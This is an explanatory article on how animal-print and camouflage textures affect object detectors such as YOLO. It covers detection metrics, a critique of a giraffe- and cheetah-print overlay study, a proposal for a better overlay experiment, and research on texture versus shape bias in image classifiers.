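# Animal-print and camouflage textures as attacks on object detectors

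## What a detector reports and what a pattern can change

An object detector is a computer vision model that locates objects in an image and names them. It draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object and gives the box a class label (such as "truck" or "horse") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Robots, surveillance cameras and driverless vehicles use detectors, often as the first component of a larger system. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's in the Black Box?* that the detector's output can then dictate what later components do.

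Detectors learn from labelled photographs, which show each kind of object with only a limited range of surfaces. Few of these photographs contain a horse with a giraffe's patches or a truck with zebra stripes, so a detector may miss or mislabel such an object. In *Study of AI Object Detection*, Hopson, Boonthum-Denecke and Mkpong-Ruffin (2026) found that a popular detector labelled a horse as a giraffe after they laid a giraffe print over its body. That print was not designed to fool the detector, but attackers can also compute patterns for this purpose, adjusting the colours and shapes step by step until the detector's score for the object falls.

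Errors of this kind have at least three causes. The pattern may be unfamiliar on that kind of object, it may resemble another class in the detector's label set, or someone may have computed it to defeat the detector. More than one cause can apply at once, and any of them can produce the same wrong label. Telling them apart depends on what a detector reports and how researchers score it.

### From image to labelled boxes

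The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which processes the whole image in a single pass. A convolutional network (the "backbone") first turns the pixels into maps of visual features. For each of many candidate boxes spread across the image, the detector then shifts the edges to fit the object more tightly and computes a score for every class. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 163,206 candidates in RetinaNet, which like YOLO is a one-stage detector. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, filters its candidates down to 1,000 before classifying them.

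The confidence score comes from the network's last layer. According to Ultralytics' *Confidence*, a glossary entry by the company behind the current YOLO models, detectors usually pass the raw output for each class through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each class is scored separately, so the scores for one box need not sum to 1. Many recent models use the highest class score as the box's confidence. Older ones such as YOLOv5 multiplied the class score by an "objectness" score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object.

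The detector then discards every box whose score is below a chosen threshold. Next, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box when several overlap heavily. According to the Ultralytics documentation, suppression compares only boxes with the same label by default, so a single animal can get two boxes, one labeled "horse" and the other "cow".

Detectors score many candidate boxes for each object, which makes them harder to fool than image classifiers, which give one answer per image. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a pattern defeats one candidate box, non-maximum suppression selects another. To erase a person from the output, a pattern has to lower the scores of all the candidates that overlap the person, often hundreds or thousands. Adding a false label is easier because it takes only one candidate with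 a high score for the wrong class.

### What the threshold decides

YOLO26, a current model, keeps boxes that score above 0.25 by default. Raising the threshold only removes boxes, starting with the lowest scores. If a pattern lowers a truck's score from 0.90 to 0.55, the output still contains a correctly labelled truck at the default threshold, but not at a threshold of 0.60. A drop in confidence therefore causes a miss only when the score falls below the threshold.

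A detector's score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct. Ultralytics notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident, so a drop of a few hundredths on a single photograph is weak evidence of how often the detector will fail.

Raising the confidence threshold usually reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more objects. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In an Ultralytics example of detecting people, a threshold of 0.25 gave a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.54, so the detector raised no false alarms but missed nearly half the people. At 0.10, recall rose to 0.80 and precision fell to 0.63. A claim that a pattern "hides" an object is therefore incomplete unless it states the threshold.

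### IoU, AP and mAP

To decide whether a box is correct, researchers compare it with a box that a human annotator drew. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU to 0.5, the usual minimum for a correct detection. The label must also match, and each real object can count as found only once.

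A correct box is a true positive (TP), any other box is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a correct box is a false negative (FN). For one class and one threshold:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Average precision (AP) removes the need to pick a threshold. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) describe the calculation in *TIDE*, a toolbox for analysing detection errors. The evaluator collects the detections of one class from all test images, sorts them from the highest score to the lowest, and computes precision and recall at each point down the list. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Some benchmarks also average the result over ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. Some papers give AP on a scale from 0 to 1, while others, including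 those that use the software library Detectron2, give it on a scale from 0 to 100.

AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If a pattern halved every score in a test set, AP would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.25 every object that had scored between 0.25 and 0.50 would disappear from the output. A success rate at a fixed threshold would reflect that loss, but it depends on a threshold chosen by hand. Wu and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

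### Misses and mislabels

Here, a miss is an object that gets no box above the threshold, and a mislabel is an object that gets a box with the wrong class. Both lower the recall of the true class, but a mislabel also produces a false positive. If a detector calls a horse a giraffe, the horse counts as a false negative for "horse" and the box counts as a false positive for "giraffe". Bolya and colleagues' scheme of error types allows for this pairing, but Hopson and colleagues record their horse only as a false positive. They also group drops in confidence with false negatives, although a box that keeps the right label and stays above the threshold is still a correct detection.

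Both errors arise when the detector's classifier tries to separate each class from the others and from "background", meaning everything not on its list. Miller and colleagues traced failures to this step on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With a threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN failed to detect 28.8% of the objects correctly and RetinaNet 32.7%. In 58% of Faster R-CNN's failures and 78% of RetinaNet's, the classifier had treated every well-placed box as background. Confusion with another class accounted for only 12% and 10% of failures, respectively. Because detectors make so many errors on ordinary photographs, an experiment on patterns needs the same objects without the pattern as a baseline.

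The mix of failures changed when the photographs were unusual. When a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of a robot, wrong labels became the leading cause of failure in both detectors. Miller and colleagues infer that the training images contained too few such viewpoints. On images from robots underground, however, confusion with the background caused 83% to 95% of failures. These experiments varied the viewpoint and the setting rather than the texture, so they did not test whether unfamiliar surfaces also produce both kinds of error, though that would be reasonable to expect.

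Suppose a detector processes 100 photographs of plain trucks and 100 of striped trucks, with one truck in each photograph and the same threshold for both sets.

| | Plain trucks | Striped trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "truck" | 92 | 70 |
| Another label only | 3 | 12 |
| No box | 5 | 18 |
| Recall for "truck" | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Mislabel rate | 3% | 12% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 18% |

With the stripes, the detector made 22 fewer correct detections, with 13 more misses and 9 more wrong labels. With 100 trucks in each group, the 13-point rise in misses has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the increase is probably real but its size is uncertain. Recall for "truck" would be the same if all 30 failures had been misses, but wrong labels can also lower precision for other classes. If all 12 wrong labels were "zebra", and the detector also found 48 real zebras in the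 test set, precision for "zebra" would fall to 48 ÷ 60, or 0.80.

Which rate matters more depends on the use. For collision avoidance, it is the miss rate, because a vehicle that brakes for any object in its path can still respond to a mislabeled truck. Software that counts only trucks leaves out all 30 striped trucks, whether they are missed or mislabeled. Misses would barely affect a wildlife survey that searches for zebras, but trucks mislabeled as zebras would inflate its count.

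### Which labels are available

A detector can report only the classes in its label set, the fixed list its developers trained it on. For the standard YOLO models, that list comes from COCO. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) compiled 272 candidate categories from existing datasets, lists of common words, and objects that children aged 4 to 8 named in their surroundings. They chose 91 by vote, also considering balance and the number of available images, and released annotations for 80.

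Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset* lists all 80 classes. Ten are animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. Tiger and lion were among the 272 candidate classes but are not in the final list. Cheetah and leopard are in neither.

A model with this label set cannot label a cheetah correctly; at best it leaves the animal without a box. Hopson and colleagues report that every leopard image they tested came out with a wrong label, and they show a cheetah that their detector called a bear. All the labels they print are on COCO's list, so these errors could have occurred even if spots posed no difficulty. The label set also makes giraffe and cheetah prints unequal as tests. A giraffe print on a horse can pull the label toward "giraffe", a class the detector has learned, but there is no cheetah class, so any wrong label a cheetah print causes must be some other item on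 the list.

### Two senses of "untrained"

Papers on this subject sometimes describe a pattern as "untrained", which can mean either that nobody optimised the pattern against a detector or that the detector's training images did not contain it. Hopson and colleagues appear to use the word in both ways. Calling the first kind of pattern "unoptimised" and the second "unfamiliar" avoids the ambiguity. Zebra stripes, for example, are unoptimised, and they are familiar on a zebra but unfamiliar on a truck.

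An optimised pattern is nearly always unfamiliar as well, and some of the harm may come from its strangeness or from its covering part of the object. Researchers can estimate this share with a control. Wu and colleagues placed various rectangles over people in photographs and measured YOLOv2's AP for "person" on a scale of 0 to 100. AP was 63.6 without a rectangle, 48.0 with a plain grey one, and 43.4 with a crop from a Seurat painting, which looks rather like the optimised pattern. With the pattern optimised against YOLOv2, it was 10.7. Most of the drop therefore came from the optimisation, but a comparison with only the bare photographs would have included about 16 to 20 points that unoptimised rectangles also cause.

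### Patches, textures and pixel changes

Attacks on vision models also differ in what they alter. Some change the values of many pixels in a digital image by amounts too small for a person to notice. In the classic example, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, such a change switches a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The attacker needs access to the image file or to the data stream between camera and model.

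A patch is a visible pattern that covers a limited area, such as a poster or the front of a shirt. A texture covers all or most of an object's surface, so some of the pattern faces the camera from any side. A giraffe print over an entire horse is a texture in this sense, even though nobody optimised it. Patches and textures can be put on real objects, where fooling a detector is harder than it is with pixel changes in a file. Wu and colleagues stress that the patterns must stay effective under different cameras, resolutions, lighting, distances and angles. Results from edited photographs do not establish that a printed version would work.

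Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and internal parameters, and can calculate how each change to the pattern would alter the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have those parameters. Wu and colleagues simulate this case by optimising a pattern on a substitute model and testing it on a different one. Success then depends on transfer, which is how well the pattern works on detectors it was not optimised against. Someone who buys a zebra-print coat needs neither the parameters nor a substitute model, and any errors the coat causes are evidence about the detector's ordinary weaknesses.

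## Cheetah and giraffe prints laid over photographs of animals

The horse that a detector labelled as a giraffe comes from what appears to be the only published test of animal prints on an object detector. Hopson and colleagues presented an early version, covering only YOLOv8, at the ADMI Symposium, a computing conference, in March 2025. Their 2026 paper repeats that material and adds YOLOv11, a later model in the same family. They first surveyed ordinary animal photographs, then pasted prints onto photographs of four animals to see whether the patterns would cause errors like those in the survey.

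### The survey of 100 photographs

Hopson and colleagues collected 100 photographs of cows, dogs, giraffes, elephants, horses, cheetahs and birds, some of them from the stock-image site Pixabay. They ran each one through a pretrained YOLOv8 and noted the label and confidence score. Cheetahs and some of the dogs got the lowest scores, though a few wrong labels had high scores. Besides the cheetah labelled "bear", they show a dog labelled "giraffe". They report that YOLOv8 mislabelled all the leopards, but leopards are not on their list of species, so they seem to use "leopard" and "cheetah" for the same animals. They don't say how many leopard photographs there were.

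They conclude that certain coat patterns cause mislabels. The cheetahs are weak evidence for this, because COCO has no cheetah class and detectors commonly mislabel objects outside their label set. According to *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), Dhamija and colleagues found that leading detectors often gave unknown objects a known label with high confidence, even though their training included a "background" class. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) attributes the problem to training on a closed list of classes, since developers cannot train a model to reject kinds of object they never show it.

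The missing class is still only an inferred explanation for the cheetah errors. Testing it would take photographs of unspotted animals that are also missing from the list, such as lions or deer, and the survey had none. The giraffes fit this explanation, since they are boldly patterned but have their own class, and Hopson and colleagues do not name them among the animals that caused problems. The explanation does not cover the dog labelled "giraffe", because "dog" is a COCO class. The dog's coat may well have caused that error, but this is only one photograph.

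A more direct check needs no new training. Ultralytics' *Open Images V7 Dataset* offers YOLOv8 models trained on 601 classes, including cheetah, leopard, jaguar and giraffe. If those models label the survey's cheetahs correctly, the missing class probably caused the original errors. If they also fail, spotted coats may themselves be hard for the detector. Scoring would need care because the 601 classes also include "Carnivore", "Mammal" and "Animal", all of which are correct for a cheetah.

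### Prints on a cow, a horse, a dog and an elephant

For the second experiment, Hopson and colleagues chose photographs of a cow, a horse, a dog and an elephant, and used Photoshop to make separate versions with a cheetah or giraffe print over each animal. They laid each print over the whole animal, over half of it, and over the body only, leaving the head and legs bare. They ran the 24 patterned images and the four originals through both detectors.

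The table gives the confidence scores. A number alone is the score for a correctly labelled box, and wrong labels are written out. If the detector drew two boxes, the table shows both.

| Animal and placement | YOLOv8, cheetah print | YOLOv8, giraffe print | YOLOv11, cheetah print | YOLOv11, giraffe print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, no print | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cow, whole | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
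| Cow, half | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91; giraffe 0.42 |
| Cow, body only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Horse, no print | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Horse, whole | dog 0.55 | giraffe 0.89 | dog 0.55 | giraffe 0.89 |
| Horse, half | 0.82; cow 0.33 | 0.87 | dog 0.89; horse 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Horse, body only | 0.63 | giraffe 0.89 | dog 0.76 | dog 0.42; giraffe 0.29 |
| Dog, no print | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
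| Dog, whole | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Dog, half | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Dog, body only | 0.88 | 0.53; bird 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Elephant, no print | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Elephant, whole | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Elephant, half | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Elephant, body only | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

If the highest-scoring box counts as the detector's answer, YOLOv8 got 3 of the 24 patterned images wrong and YOLOv11 got 5 wrong. All eight errors were on the horse. The cow, dog and elephant kept their correct top label in all 36 tests, and the cow and elephant never scored below 0.86. But the dog's score in full cheetah print fell from 0.83 to 0.50 with YOLOv8 and from 0.93 to 0.34 with YOLOv11. Of the 21 images that YOLOv8 labelled correctly, 7 scored higher with a print than without one. YOLOv11 had no such cases.

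Hopson and colleagues write that the prints, especially over the full body, "can greatly reduce the accuracy of object detection". This is true of their horse, which lost its label under both full-body prints in both detectors, but not of the other three animals. With one animal in four affected, the 95% confidence interval for the share of animals on which such prints would fool a detector runs from under 1% to about 81%. Counting the 24 images as separate trials would give a misleadingly narrow interval, since six of them use the same photograph of the horse.

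The paper also claims that the prints can make the detectors "fail to detect objects entirely", and it mentions animals that went undetected. But every cell in its tables has at least one box, so the tables contain no misses. The paper describes the tabulated images as a subset, and misses may have occurred in others, though it shows none. The lowest score it gives is 0.29, just above the default threshold of 0.25 in Ultralytics' software. At a threshold of 0.60, each detector would have missed three of the patterned animals, two of them in full cheetah print.

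They also misdefine the two kinds of error, describing a false negative as an object that is "wrongly detected" and a false positive as one that has been "misidentified", which mean nearly the same thing. By the standard definitions, and assuming that every box fits its animal, YOLOv8 made three false negatives and five false positives on the patterned images, and YOLOv11 made four and seven. The horse in half cheetah print doesn't count as a false negative for YOLOv11 because the model also drew a correct "horse" box around it, with 0.78 confidence.

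Some of the YOLOv11 figures may be copying errors. Six of its 24 results for patterned images are identical to YOLOv8's, including the horse labelled "dog" at 0.55, while all four scores for the original photographs differ. A few matches could be coincidence, since many of the scores are close to 0.9. But for the horse in full giraffe print, the text gives YOLOv11's score as 0.58, while the table gives 0.89, the same as YOLOv8's. The label was still wrong according to the text, so this discrepancy doesn't change the count of five errors. If labels were miscopied in the other matching results, the true count may be slightly different. In any case, two extra errors on one horse are not evidence that the newer model is more vulnerable.

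### Does it matter where the print goes?

Hopson and colleagues say their research "proved" that the placement of the print plays a significant role. Across both detectors, the top label was wrong in 4 of 16 images with the print over the whole animal, 3 of 16 with the print on the body only, and 1 of 16 with the print on half the animal. All of these errors came from the horse, which was mislabelled in 4 of 4, 3 of 4 and 1 of 4 images respectively. More coverage may well cause more errors, but the evidence comes from one photograph, and some of the confidence scores do not fit. With YOLOv8, the dog scored 0.84 in full giraffe print but only 0.53 when the print left its head and legs bare. YOLOv11 labelled the horse a dog with higher confidence when cheetah print covered half of it (0.89) than when the print covered all of it (0.55).

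The paper also does not specify which half of the animal the print covers in the "half" placement. A print over the front would hide the head, unlike one over the hindquarters. Any difference between the placements could come from the area covered or from the parts that remain visible.

The body-only placement is the most informative of the three because it leaves the head and legs unchanged. The authors wanted to find out whether the models associate patterns with particular animals "instead of focusing on the actual shape". With a giraffe print on the horse's body, YOLOv8 detected "giraffe" at 0.89, the same score as with full coverage, even though the horse's head was visible. YOLOv11's scores were much lower, with "dog" at 0.42 and "giraffe" at 0.29. So the pattern outweighed the visible shape at least once. Experiments that vary texture and shape separately, for example by swapping textures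 on rendered objects, could test whether detectors do this in general.

### Why "giraffe" with one print and "dog" with the other

The wrong labels depend strongly on the print. With the giraffe print, three of the four wrong top labels are "giraffe", and in the fourth case "giraffe" is the second label. YOLOv11 also drew an extra "giraffe" box on the cow in half giraffe print. With the cheetah print, all four wrong top labels are "dog", and "giraffe" never appears.

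A likely explanation is that the label set has a giraffe class but no cheetah class, though Hopson and colleagues do not test this. A cheetah print can still lower the score for "horse", and the top label is then whichever other class scores highest.

*Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015) tested CaffeNet, a pretrained image classifier that does have separate classes for leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, on a picture of a leopard-print sofa. CaffeNet classified it as a jaguar. Khurshudov suggests that spots are a convenient way to recognise big cats, and that the training images contained too few spotted sofas to teach the model otherwise. The error is consistent with the label-set explanation, which predicts that the wrong label would be a spotted cat, but the test used only one picture and a classifier rather than a detector.

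One result fits less well. YOLOv11's top label for the horse with giraffe print on its body was "dog", which may be the next-best label for that photograph whatever the print. The detectors' scores for every class on the original photograph would help to settle this by showing whether "dog" was already second, but the paper lists only the final boxes.

Hopson and colleagues assume that the horse was labelled a giraffe because the two animals have similar bodies and differ mainly in the length of the neck. This is compatible with the label-set explanation, since the patches might need a suitable body to change the label. It would also account for the elephant, which looks like no other animal on COCO's list. It does not explain why the cheetah print turned the horse into a dog, or why the cow, which is built more like a horse than the elephant is, never lost its top label.

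For the cow, they suggest instead that cows' own markings can resemble a giraffe's, which would make a patchy cow more familiar to the detector than a patchy horse. But a patchy elephant should be less familiar than either, and the elephant scored at least 0.86 in all 12 tests. Judging by that photograph, an unfamiliar pattern alone is not enough to cause a mislabel.

Nobody computed these prints to defeat a detector, so deliberate optimisation cannot explain any effect they have. The authors nonetheless call them "adversarial patches", which they define as patterns intentionally designed to manipulate a model. They also cite work by Bai and colleagues, in which patches covering less than 2% of an image succeeded 99% of the time. Bai and colleagues designed those patches to fool image-recognition systems, so their success rate does not show what a cheetah print can do.

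### Weaknesses of the design

The largest weakness is the single photograph per animal. The horse may have been easier to mislabel than other horses because of its pose, its size in the frame or the background, and one photograph isn't enough to rule this out.

The experiment also had no control pattern. Besides changing an animal's markings, a pasted print can hide the fur, flatten the shading that shows the animal's form, and leave hard edges where the print stops. Hopson and colleagues do not describe how they blended the prints with the photographs, so the size of these side effects is unknown. They could be considerable, since even a plain grey rectangle lowered AP in Wu and colleagues' person-detection experiment, and a horse painted flat brown might have lost its label too.

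The paper does not say which size of YOLOv8 or YOLOv11 was used, and size affects accuracy. For the current YOLO26 models, Ultralytics lists an mAP on COCO of 40.9 out of 100 for the smallest and 57.5 for the largest. The paper also does not identify the "YOLOv8 open database" that supplied some of its photographs. If that means COCO, the detectors may have been trained on some of the test photographs, which would make the scores for the original images unusually high.

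The authors acknowledge that they tested only edited images, not printed patterns. Yet in the same discussion they write that patterns printed on objects can deceive detectors in the same way as digital overlays. Nothing in their experiment supports this, and they list printed and worn patterns as future work.

### A better overlay test

A stronger version of the experiment could use COCO's segmentation masks, which trace the outline of each object, so that a script could apply a print to hundreds of animals without any work in Photoshop. The photographs should come from COCO's validation set of 5,000 images or another source that the detector was not trained on. To preserve the shading, the script can replace the coat's colours while keeping its light and dark areas.

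Each photograph would then go through the detector several times, with a different overlay each time:

| Overlay | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline error rate |
| The animal's own coat, cut out and pasted back | Traces of the editing |
| A plain coat in the print's average colour | Loss of the normal coat |
| A scrambled giraffe print | An unfamiliar pattern in giraffe colours |
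| An intact giraffe print | Resemblance to a class in the label set |

The most important control is the scrambled print, made by cutting the giraffe print into small tiles and shuffling them. This keeps the colours but breaks up the patches. If the scrambled print causes as many errors as the intact one, the detector is reacting to how unusual the animal looks. Resemblance to a giraffe is the better explanation if the intact print causes many more errors and most of the extra errors are "giraffe" labels. Tests of optimised textures use reference patterns for a similar purpose.

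More than one print is necessary, or the result might hold only for giraffes. Zebra print would be a good addition because zebra is also a COCO class, so an intact print should produce the label "zebra" and a scrambled one should not. Cheetah and leopard prints would show what happens when no class matches the pattern. Repeating the procedure on trucks and sofas would show whether an animal print can still produce an animal label when the object has no legs or head.

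Every overlay goes on the same photographs, so the prints can be compared photograph by photograph. Suppose that, out of 200 photographs, 40 produce an error only with the intact print and 10 only with the scrambled print. The error rate is then 15 percentage points higher with the intact print, with a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. That would establish that the shape of the patches matters. Photographs of the same animal should count as one group, or the calculated margin will be too small.

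The results should give misses and mislabels separately, at a stated threshold, and list every wrong label with its frequency. Extra boxes should also be counted separately, because a detector can detect the pattern itself as an object. Banks, Mkpong-Ruffin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Object Detection Vulnerabilities in the Age of YOLO v11*, tried to optimise a patch against YOLOv11. The patch failed to hide anything, but the detector labelled it "teddy bear" or "person". The researchers describe this as correct identification, although standard scoring counts it as a false positive. An overlay test that recorded only the animal's own label would omit these detections.

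Running the same images through the Ultralytics models with 601 classes would test the label-set explanation. If it is right, these models should tend to apply "Cheetah" or "Leopard" to a horse in cheetah print that the COCO model labels "dog". If they still label it "dog", the spots are not acting as a sign of a spotted cat, and the mislabel must have another cause, perhaps the photograph or the editing.

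## Laboratory tests of whether networks rely on texture or shape

A detector changed its label for a horse when the horse's body had a giraffe print, even though the head was still visible. That result came from a single photograph, but vision researchers have run much larger experiments on whether neural networks recognise objects by texture or shape. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, so the results do not apply directly to detectors.

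### The cue-conflict test

The best-known experiment sets texture against shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. In their main example, the classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a tabby cat with 71% confidence. After they gave the cat an elephant's skin texture, the top label was "Indian elephant" at 64%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

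The full set contained 1,280 images from 16 everyday classes, such as bear, bottle and truck. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so wrong answers could not be due to source pictures the networks failed to recognise. Ten people saw each of the same images for a fraction of a second and chose its class by clicking one of 16 icons.

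The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network classifies 1,200 of these images. It gives the shape's class for 200, the texture's class for 600 and some other class for 400. Its shape bias is 200 ÷ 800, or 25%, and its texture bias is 75%. The calculation excludes the 400 other answers, so a network with only 20 shape decisions and 60 texture decisions would get the same score.

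People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the bias to the training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture alone is often enough to identify the object. When they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results, shape bias rose to 81%.

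They also used their networks as the backbone of a detector, Faster R-CNN. A network trained on both original and repainted photographs, then fine-tuned on the originals, raised mAP on Pascal VOC, a standard detection benchmark, from the ordinary network's 70.7 to 75.1 out of 100. They took this as a sign that shape helps detection. But the network trained only on repainted photographs, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 70.6, no better than the ordinary network, so a higher shape bias does not by itself make a better detector.

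In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the outline of one object out of a photograph of another texture instead of using style transfer. The resulting images, sharp silhouettes on a white background, look more like a printed coat than the images in the main test do. The networks followed the texture less strongly on these images. Geirhos and colleagues consider this result harder to interpret because the images do not separate texture from shape as clearly.

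### Animal skins on household objects

Style transfer produces images that don't look like real photographs. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, made more realistic images with software that renders 3D models in chosen poses and settings. They wrapped household objects, including a mug, a teapot, a hammer and a banana, in seven animal skins (cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger and zebra). They report eight objects and 56 combinations, but their list names ten objects.

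The next test used ResNet-18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet. Of the renderings it had labelled correctly with the original surface, it still recognised only 5% to 10% after the skin was changed. The loss was about the same for every skin, and the wrong labels usually matched the skin better than the object. This suggests that a print can lead a classifier to label an object as an animal even when the object has no legs or head.

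The pitcher was an exception, because its most common wrong label was "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape. If so, other classes with varied surfaces in the training photographs should also be less vulnerable to a strange print.

The size of the loss is less certain than the figures suggest. Leclerc and colleagues did not test a plain or abstract surface, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from removing the original surface and how much from adding the animal skin. They also counted only renderings that the network had initially classified correctly, so any change could lower the score but not raise it. Some objects were hard to recognise from the start. ResNet-18 identified the mug only 13.4% of the time and the bowl 17.5%, even in an easy pose on a white background.

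### Suppressing one cue at a time

Shape bias measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this is a poor guide to which cue a network needs in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. A network might depend heavily on an animal's outline and still classify an image as an elephant when elephant skin is the more conspicuous cue. A forced choice between shape and texture also leaves out colour.

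Critics also find practical faults in the cue-conflict images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may be responding to those instead. It also repaints the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background. When the researchers removed the texture around the object, networks' shape-bias scores rose, although the object's shape was the same.

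Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up the outline but leaves many parts whole.
- To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
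- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The score is accuracy on the damaged images divided by accuracy on the originals. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table gives the scores for people and some of the networks as percentages.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
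| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50, EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. CLIP ViT is also a transformer, but it was trained to match images to captions.

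With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 27.6% when shuffling broke up the parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Better training considerably reduced this reliance in the same architecture. ConvNeXtV2 and the transformers also did well, and CLIP's results were closest to those of people, but EfficientNet did slightly worse than the basic ResNet-50.

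The tests in the table did not remove the two cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost 3.5 times as much accuracy from the shuffle as from the filter. Dividing each loss by the share of the cue removed lowers that ratio to about 2. This correction is crude, since accuracy need not fall in proportion, but the loss from disrupting local shape is still larger. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet, which may cause some of the loss.

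The two studies agree more about global shape than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the basic ResNet-50 did lose slightly more accuracy from smoothing (20.5%) than from the 3 × 3 shuffle (16.8%). Much of the disagreement is about small contours. Style transfer copies many of them as part of the texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues count them as shape.

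How much networks rely on texture or shape also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five sets of aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on all five, while shuffling did less harm than it did with ordinary photographs. This makes sense because fields and residential areas have typical patterns but no fixed outline. However, these networks classified whole scenes, and a vehicle detector for aerial images may depend less on texture. For medical images, colour was often the most important cue.

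### The dispute over texture bias

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that ResNet-50 has no strong texture bias, but they criticise both methods. They showed cue-conflict images to people, who often could not recognise the textures. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

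Measured shape bias also depends on how the test is scored. Cue-conflict tests normally consider only a small set of classes and ignore the network's other labels. Scored this way, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested identified the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, on average. With the full label set, the figures were 4% and 21%, and most images got neither label. Shape bias calculated from these averages would be 40% with the small set and 16% with the full set. The full set is the better guide to a detector, which can report any class on its list.

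The replacement test shows each cue separately. It uses ten classes that people can recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they can recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct label, so second place scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

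Kim and colleagues also object that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture. Burgert and colleagues concede that their filter leaves some texture visible and that no transformation can isolate a cue completely.

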